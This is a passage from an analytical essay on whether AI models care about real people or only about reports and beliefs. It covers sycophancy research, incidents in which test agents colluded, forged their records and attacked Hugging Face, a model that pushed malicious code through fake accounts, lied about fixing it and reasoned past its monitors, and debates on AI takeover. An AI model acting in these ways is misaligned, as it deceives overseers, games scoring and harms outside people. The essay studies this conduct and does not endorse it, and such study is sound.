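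The small stakes help make the scenario believable, because chasing a refund is an ordinary job for an assistant. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models may recognize high-stakes scenarios as tests, because developers probably don't yet use models for such work. It is harder to get the model to believe that the volunteers exist. Researchers have told models about many invented executives, founders and colleagues, and newer models have probably read about some of those tests. To be believed, a laboratory would need a way of vouching for real people that it never used for invented ones.

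## Language models in use: flattery, graders and real people

Assistants in everyday use mostly talk to real people, so nobody has to convince the model that they exist. The other influences on its behavior are uncontrolled, though, and developers rarely learn whether the advice helped.

### Flattery

Chatbot users can click a thumbs-up under a reply. The click is a small version of Ana's record, because users usually give it to advice that helped but can also give it to advice that was merely pleasant to read.

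On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) traces the trouble partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People who tried the update before its release liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

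When OpenAI tied the reward more closely to users' approval, the model's behavior shifted toward what users approved of. This is expected if reward training can favor good reports over good outcomes. But it leaves open whether the model had come to want approval or had only picked up a manner that the ratings reinforced.

Flattery also extends well beyond one bad update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When users described deceiving someone, breaking the law or causing other harm, the models still endorsed it 47 percent of the time. In experiments with more than 2,400 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated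 its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

Models also go along with false beliefs. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered mathematical statements to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, produced a "proof" 29 percent of the time. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked models to warn patients off Tylenol and recommend acetaminophen instead, although these are the same drug. Some models complied every time.

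Developers can reduce flattery. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave flattering replies to under 6 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o. But the companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the figures are a better guide to what such training can produce than to how today's assistants behave.

A flattering model may value approving text, or it may misjudge what helps, since encouragement often does help. The drug example counts against simple ignorance, because the models could match the brand name to the generic one. When the prompt reminded them to recall the facts and allowed them to refuse, the GPT models refused most of the time. They used what they knew only when prompted, which looks like a habit of doing as asked. But a model that wanted approval might also have started refusing, since a user who invites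 a refusal won't resent one.

To separate these readings, a user could tell the model that its reply will go straight to a friend, who will act on it, and that the user will never see it. A model that flatters to win the user's approval would then have no reason to flatter, while one that flatters from habit would probably keep flattering. A model that had misjudged what helps would also continue, but should stop once it learned that its encouragement was doing harm.

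The best evidence that a model wants approval would be that it takes extra steps to get it. Wang and colleagues' models did this to some extent when they avoided questions with unwelcome answers. But habit explains nearly everything researchers have measured within a single reply, and explains it more simply than a desire for approval would. Habit is a much poorer explanation for agents that spend days trying to find out how they will be scored.

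### Attention to graders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents (models that use software tools to work through many steps) on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined why they did it in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

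Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the exercises, and they still tried to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings that served as proof of success. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a string obtained the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other agents' attempts, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that learning about the scorer seemed to be their main motive, ahead of stealing answers.

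OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents. An agent could have submitted its string and passed. The agents gave up a passing score because of a false belief about how a hidden judge would view them.

The agents may still have cared about more than their inputs. They were working for a verdict that would come after they had finished, and some left automatic messages for the others to receive once their own runs had ended. If they valued the verdict for itself, they valued something in the world outside their own observations. Everitt and Hutter had warned about values of this kind when they noted that the state of a sensor is also a state of the world. An agent can therefore care about something beyond the text it is given, even if that thing is a score rather than a person.

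At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering their own records, or about half under looser criteria. About 7 percent falsified parts of their records, in what seem to have been small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, never a human.

But concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the others how to cheat. These volunteers often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that were running out of time or believed their score was already lost. Still, some crashed or ended their own runs this way. METR found that agents joined the attack because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

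They also recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes in reading the transcripts, and could not question the unreleased model that did most of the damage. The agents under investigation also had reason to think about scoring, because they knew that a scorer existed and many could not pass honestly. An assistant that advises Ana's family faces no such test, so we can't infer from these numbers how often it would think about a grader.

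### The maintainer who was real

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a case involving an identifiable person. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

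In the worst run, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), another developer warned about the danger. The model dismissed the problem as an "honest mistake", pretended to have fixed it and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

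Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though the institute had invented them for the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, its conduct is little evidence of how it would treat a person. In August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

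To find out, the institute replayed the incident with simulated tools, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and added to that summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

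After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

So facts about the person changed only what the model said, and it took an instruction to change its actions. It is as if Ana's assistant kept falsifying her record after learning that she was really ill, but usually stopped when told that the hospital forbade it.

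Mythos 5 was the most extreme of the seven models the institute compared in these replays. All of them except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

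### Disbelief, weak care or words alone

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the maintainer's being real, *h* the cost it attaches to harming a real person, and *g* the value it places on finishing its task. If it weighs these against each other, it will attack when

*g* > *p h*.

The model might attack out of disbelief, because *p* is low. It might also attack out of weak care, because *h* is smaller than *g*, in which case it would attack even if it were certain about the maintainer. Or *h* might be zero whenever the model acts, and its concern for people might appear only in its answers about them.

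Disbelief alone does not easily explain the replays. If harming a person mattered four times as much to Mythos 5 as finishing the task, it would attack only when *p* was below one quarter. It would have had to stay that doubtful in all 25 runs, even though it told questioners in the same circumstances that a real person would suffer.

The model's reasons for doubt were also poor. The institute listed 15 kinds of argument it considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Usually it noted that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, though the year was 2026. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Weaker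 Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that would let it continue.

Anthropic found the same bias in September 2026 when it examined four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. In one, Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a website where Python programmers get most of their add-on software. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model pieces of the evidence from that run, without the surrounding task, they were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. In July, Anthropic had said that these incidents looked closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September, conceding that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

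But the same investigation gives disbelief some support. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous, although clearer hints had made little difference to its behavior. An agent with no concern for real people, or for rules about them, would have carried on. XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's October analysis also supports this explanation. Attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, although the model almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

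Perhaps Mythos 5 resembles the students who declined to press a free button that would have shown them how their choice affected a stranger. They needed an excuse only because they minded hurting the stranger at least a little. Similarly, if the model gave harm no weight, it would not need a bad argument that nobody was there. On this reading, it has something like belief-based values and avoids concluding that it is hurting someone.

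The models could also be making these excuses for an audience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. The company's monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. Many attacks involved no excuse at all. In the institute's replays, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harming real people or systems.

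The idea that a model cares only about words is most plausible as a claim about training. The institute suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. A model can learn to answer questions about harm considerately without learning to act considerately throughout a thirty-hour task when something else is at stake. That needn't mean it values considerate words, since a disposition can fail in situations that training never covered.

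The best explanation seems to be that the model cared weakly, and that the task outweighed this care while convenient beliefs eased it. The model stopped when the facts were undeniable or the prohibition was explicit, and otherwise it carried on with the task. But whatever held it back may not have been care, since a model can know that it is breaking a rule without minding what happens to the person the rule protects. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5's internal activations indicated that the model was aware that its reckless acts were transgressive as it committed them.

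Anthropic describes the misalignment in its own incidents as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to hide evidence. The institute suspects that training may have favored models that reach convenient conclusions, because those conclusions let them finish their tasks. Anthropic found such reasoning in its training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, and additional training aimed at good conduct reduced it. Neither organization has identified the cause.

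The incidents all arose in tests of hacking ability, where the model's job was to attack something. But agents have also targeted real people outside such tests. Anthropic recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The plan made sense only if the maintainer was a real person who would mind being attacked, so the agent was using a working model of his feelings to put pressure on him.

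### Newer models

The institute also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios similar to the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and which kind of reason appeared more often in its reasoning when it stopped before trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
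| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same attitude might well have gone through with the attack. The 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89 percent of its runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

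Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. The institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer models did so much more often.

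Models' awareness of being tested is still growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the essayist cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, which look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. The audits found such signs in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information on whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

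In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that cared about people might do the same, since there was nobody to hurt, but Mythos 5 had also said that a real person was simulated.

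### Models that gave up their score

In the institute's scenarios, stopping usually meant failing the exercise. One run of Opus 5 rejected an attack on outsiders as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do", and gave up a route to the flag it was supposed to capture. The agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face passed up what its peers saw as their best chance of a passing score. These models put something ahead of the score, as GPT-5.5 did when it disobeyed a founder and warned his investors.

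In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an internal research model spent much of its run checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into outsiders' accounts. When it eventually realised its mistake, it stopped at once, and unlike Mythos 5, it admitted its bias when questioned. This is the clearest apparent case of concern for real people, but the model may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from points along the way.

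A model could also stop because it believes it lacks permission. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The clues changed its view of what it was allowed to do without giving it any new information about whether anyone would get hurt.

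In these tests, following the scope rules and caring about people nearly always lead to the same action, and the institute counts "out of scope" and "harmful" as a single reason. Researchers could tell these motives apart with two more scenarios. In one, the instructions would put off limits a machine that belonged to nobody and held nothing of value. In the other, they would permit an attack on a system that a stranger depended on for medical care, and the model would be able to discover this. A model that only follows the rules would leave the first machine alone and attack the second system.

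## What each kind of care would mean for people

The maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked could refuse its code, and the institute could end the test. People might not be able to stop a much more capable AI in these ways. Suppose an AI can get whatever it values, and its values include a concern for people that it learned from text. What happens to people then depends on what that concern takes as its input. The outcomes below are inferences from the definitions of the three kinds of value, not predictions, since nobody knows which kind or mixture a future AI will have.

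### Letters from nobody

Suppose the AI has a yearly budget of a billion units to spend on its concern for people (all the numbers here are invented). Looking after one real person costs 1,000 units, and people who are well write cheerful letters. A set of equally convincing letters from someone who doesn't exist costs 1 unit.

| What the AI does with its budget | People who are well | Sets of cheerful letters | People it believes are well |
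|---|---|---|---|
| Looks after people | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Writes the letters itself | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |
| Edits its own beliefs | 0 | 0 | As many as it likes |

An AI with state-based values cares about people themselves, so it would look after a million real people. An AI with observation-based values cares about the reports it receives, so it would invent a billion correspondents who report that they are well. An AI with belief-based values cares about what it believes, so it would edit its own beliefs until it believed that people were well.

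In Ana's hospital, forgery was worth 1 and honest treatment 0.7, so a moderate risk of an audit made treatment the better choice. Here forgery is worth a thousand times as much as honest work. The AI would keep forging even if it expected auditors to destroy 99 percent of the letters, because the remaining 10 million sets would still outnumber the million that real people would write. Greater ability can therefore make an observation-based AI worse for people even if its values don't change.

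It might still tolerate people while it needed them to run power stations or while they could switch it off. After that, they would only be using energy and materials that could go into letters.

Such an AI might also keep people alive without caring about their well-being. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) condenses a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one of its examples, an AI trained on human approval discovers that it can best meet its goal by drugging people so that they express happiness. The AI is acting on real people, but it values only their expressions of happiness.

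To make letters from invented correspondents convincing, the AI might simulate the writers in great detail, perhaps enough for them to have experiences. It would have no reason to make them happy as long as their letters sounded happy.

A belief-based AI would have to tamper with its own memory or reasoning, which a very capable one could probably do. It might then want much less from the world than an AI that collects letters, since a single edit could be enough. But the belief has to last, and messages saying that things are going badly could undermine it. Before making the edit, the AI would therefore have a reason to silence the people who send such messages or to block what they send. Afterwards it would believe that everyone was well and see no need to check.

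### Real people and the wrong idea of them

An AI with state-based concern for people needs actual people, and no number of letters can replace them. This removes the danger described in the table's last two rows. Other dangers remain, and all of them can arise even when the AI knows exactly what it is doing.

It might care about the wrong things, such as whether an archive of happy biographies exists, much as Ana's assistant might have wanted her record to read "recovered" for its own sake.

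An AI's concept of a person might change. If a better world model leaves the AI's old goals undefined, as in de Blanc's ontological crises, it has to decide what now counts as a person. If it concludes that people are patterns of information, it could scan everyone's brain, use the bodies for something else and record no deaths. Soares says that most people he meets would call that dying, even if the AI later ran the scans.

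An AI's concept of a good life might also differ from ours from the start. A model that learns about good lives from text learns about the parts people write about, such as weddings, recoveries and reunions. It might then arrange an endless series of real weddings and recoveries, which would require people to fall ill first. This AI would have state-based values, meaning that it cares about people's actual lives rather than reports about them, but its concept of a good life would still be biased toward the events people write about.

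An AI might also care about people in general but not about anyone in particular. In the discussion between Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described below, one participant hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. An AI could feel the same way about us. If it could create new people who were content on 100 units a year, its budget would support ten million of them instead of a million of us.

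### A trillionth of an AI's concern

In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued online about whether an AI with much larger aims of its own would leave anything for people. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a big sacrifice. He thinks humans have some of this kindness, since they care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want, and he expects that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak creatures. Because humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, he finds it strange to be about 90 percent sure, as he takes Soares and Yudkowsky to be, that an AI's kindness will come to less than a trillionth of its resources.

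A trillionth of an AI's resources may be plenty, since a trillionth of the sun's output is about twenty times the energy humanity uses today. Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

The AI also has to consider what sparing people would cost it. Let *k* be the share of its concern that goes to people and *c* the share of its other aims that it would lose by sparing them. It will spare them if, roughly,

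*k* > *c*.

One participant estimated that leaving the Earth alone might delay an AI's expansion into space by a month, and Christiano thought that was about right for keeping the planet habitable. If the AI expects to use what it gains for ten billion years and cares equally about every year, a month's delay loses about eight trillionths of the total value. If it instead values each year 10 percent less than the one before, the delay loses almost 1 percent, and *k* has to be about a billion times larger for it to spare people. So an impatient AI could kill everyone even if it cared about people as much as a patient AI that spared them.

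Christiano also argues that messy values make a little kindness more likely because they give it more chances to appear. If an AI has 1,000 independent drives and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as their need to trade favors and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if so many separate causes can produce kindness, then kindness is probably less of a fluke than Yudkowsky thinks. He added that AIs will have causes of their own, since they learn by imitating humans and their developers reward them for being kind or at least appearing so.

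Even so, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, partly because an AI that cared a little could still kill them in a conflict or through rapid industrialisation.

Soares's main reply is that this kind of kindness is underdefined. An AI could satisfy weak agents' preferences by granting every wish, which only the most careful people would survive. It could give a baby what the baby wants now, or let the baby grow up first. It could follow what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares thinks most of these versions would go badly for us. If only one kind of kindness in a hundred would help, the 63 percent in the example above falls to about 1 percent.

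He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for. An agent can leave even a tiny preference unsatisfied when there is a nearby alternative it likes better.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. If the creatures we are trying to help hate what we propose, most of us will try something else, and we don't need a theory of their ideal preferences to see that they would rather not die. Soares worried less about people rejecting help than about them endorsing each step towards a future they would have hated at the start. But the exchange led him to give a little more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

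Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, or of pleasure in power over others. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want, but he saw much less in an AI's training than in human evolution that would favor spite.

Christiano's argument depends on state-based care, because he defines kindness by what the cows actually get. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on letters from contented people wouldn't be kind in his sense. Rewarding an AI for appearing kind can make it care about appearances, which weakens one of his reasons for hope. Soares's objection applies fully even to an AI that cares about real people and is never fooled about them.

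### A narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general version of the same objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call caring about people in the right way a narrow target. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't therefore 95 percent nice, and won't necessarily give humanity a proportionate share of the future.

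Their disagreement with Christiano is easier to see if we write the AI's utility as

(1 − *k*)*A* + *kH*,

where *A* stands for its other aims and *H* for its version of human welfare. Christiano's hope is that *H* is about right and *k* is greater than zero. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that *H* itself would be wrong, in which case a larger *k* might not help. In their thought experiment, an AI has every human value except a liking for novelty, and it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close would probably be able to finish the job.

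They also consider an AI that picks up "free people getting what they want" from its training text, as one preference among millions. Among other things, it might:

- confine humanity for good to the values of the 2020s;
- satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love;
- count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind;
- move everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the controls rules until the stars die out.

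They present these as examples, not predictions. In each one, the AI brings about a real state of affairs and isn't deceived about it, so the narrow-target argument doesn't depend on the AI caring about observations. Yudkowsky's item 19 is about whether designers can point an AI's goals at the world at all, and the narrow-target argument would still apply if they could.

*A* and *H* are separate in the formula, but the supplement argues that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it first.

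Long lists of bad outcomes don't show that a good one is unlikely, though, because training doesn't pick values at random from a list. Most cooks follow a recipe correctly, even though there are far more ways to misunderstand it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the book relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection, which had no engineers to pause the process, test the results and make changes. He considers the difficulty of alignment an open question.

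Yudkowsky and Soares concede that designers wouldn't need to list every human value. In principle, designers could build an AI that wants to do what people mean and lets people correct it. This would point *H* at humanity's own aims, much as Demski suggested for the people with depression. Yudkowsky and Soares think building such an AI is far beyond current methods.

### Concepts that come early

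Another page of the supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, says that learning from human writing does make the target easier to hit, "but this doesn't help much." Its analogy is a million monkeys at typewriters, who won't produce the works of Shakespeare. If you ask only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct their typing errors, their chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that words like "love" and "kindness" are prominent in a model's thinking, and that drives loosely related to them might survive in a superintelligence. But they believe a complex tangle of machinery controls these systems, and they point to chatbots that seemed to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

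The monkey comparison illustrates how small the chance is supposed to be, but it isn't a reason to think the chance is that small. Monkeys type at random, whereas training pushes a model towards human writing. The dispute is over whether training also pushes the model's motives towards what the writing is about.

Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in late 2025, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, shortly before he was due to start work at Anthropic. He points out that evolution couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no such concept, whereas a language model has to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. It could understand them without caring about them, but he thinks having the concepts so early makes it more likely that its motives will involve them. He adds that people who count a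 model's strange behavior as evidence that alignment is hard should count its good behavior in new situations as evidence the other way.

Carlsmith's point gives us more reason to expect human-like care, but it doesn't settle which kind, because a model also learns early what it means to seem helpful and to satisfy a reviewer, and these are human concepts too.

He concedes that AIs built with current methods will probably have somewhat alien motives, and that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a world with almost nothing of value. Even a superintelligence with exactly the right goals might take over to achieve them, so perfect state-based care could still leave people without control of their future.

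For this reason, he doesn't want to rely on AIs sharing our goals. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power because of the kind of action it is. Such an agent won't tell a lie now even if refusing means telling five lies later. Its idea of lying needn't match ours exactly, as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it meets. An image classifier can likewise be useful even if it makes some mistakes no person would.

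Motives like these would make it matter less whether an AI cared about observations or states. An assistant that cared only about Ana's record but never wrote a false entry would have to treat her. Carlsmith acknowledges the standard objection that an AI with strong goals will look for the nearest route its rules don't block. For example, Ana's assistant could transfer its sickest patients to another hospital, so that every record it kept would truthfully read "recovered". And if training rewards actions that *look* obedient to a grader, the same problem arises with obedience, because the AI could learn to care about either obeying or appearing to obey.

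Carlsmith is confident only about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He would use them to make later systems safer. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if they have strange drives.

### Whether the character would grow up

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Bostock (2026) argues against the hope that a caring character would stay caring. Bostock accepts, for the sake of argument, the persona selection model's claim that training selects a character, and that this works well at present. For example, a friendly character controlling a coffee-making robot won't consider kicking aside a baby in its way, or will reject the idea if it comes up.

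But the training text contains no real superintelligence for the model to imitate. The model would have to work out how a superintelligent version of the character behaves, including in choices that no human has had the concepts to describe. Bostock uses nonsense verbs for these choices, asking what today's Claude would think about "plorking" something as opposed to "warthing" it.

People adjust their goals when they learn something new about the world, and Bostock thinks they do so in a particular, messy way that began with simple rewards in infancy. A model that becomes superintelligent through enormous amounts of rewarded programming and mathematics would adjust its goals by a different process, so it would probably end up with different values. In a comment, Bostock compares this to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and having a friend shoot an arrow at the same wall later. The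 arrow will most likely miss the paint. Natural latents don't solve this problem, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would make better predictions than we do.

This argument applies even if the character always cares about real people rather than about observations, because its idea of what is good for them could still drift away from ours. The argument does assume that small differences in values would be disastrous, which Carlsmith grants only for systems that pursue their goals with extreme force.

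One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also lack a kind superintelligence to imitate. Bostock had compared a particular way of training AI with an unspecified way for people to grow wiser. The commenter wrote that choosing embryos for intelligence might be safe but could raise intelligence only to a limited extent, while altering adult brains might change people's values much as training changes a model's.

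A second reply was that motives should not change suddenly at superintelligence, because those that training has strengthened all along will mostly persist. This commenter worried instead about a character that had only ever pretended to be virtuous and stopped pretending once it had enough power. Unlike Bostock's fear, this one is about care for appearances. Such a character would have been dangerous from the beginning, but its weakness would have hidden the danger.

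Another commenter proposed that developers could avoid the problem at first by building AIs of about human ability to do safety research, and leaving most of the work on superintelligence to them. The training text does cover characters of that ability. The proposal is close to Carlsmith's plan, and Bostock's argument has much less force against it. But it depends on the AIs caring whether their methods work. If they cared only about their reviewers' approval, they might produce a safety plan that merely looked sound. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If so, the reviewers would approve the plan.
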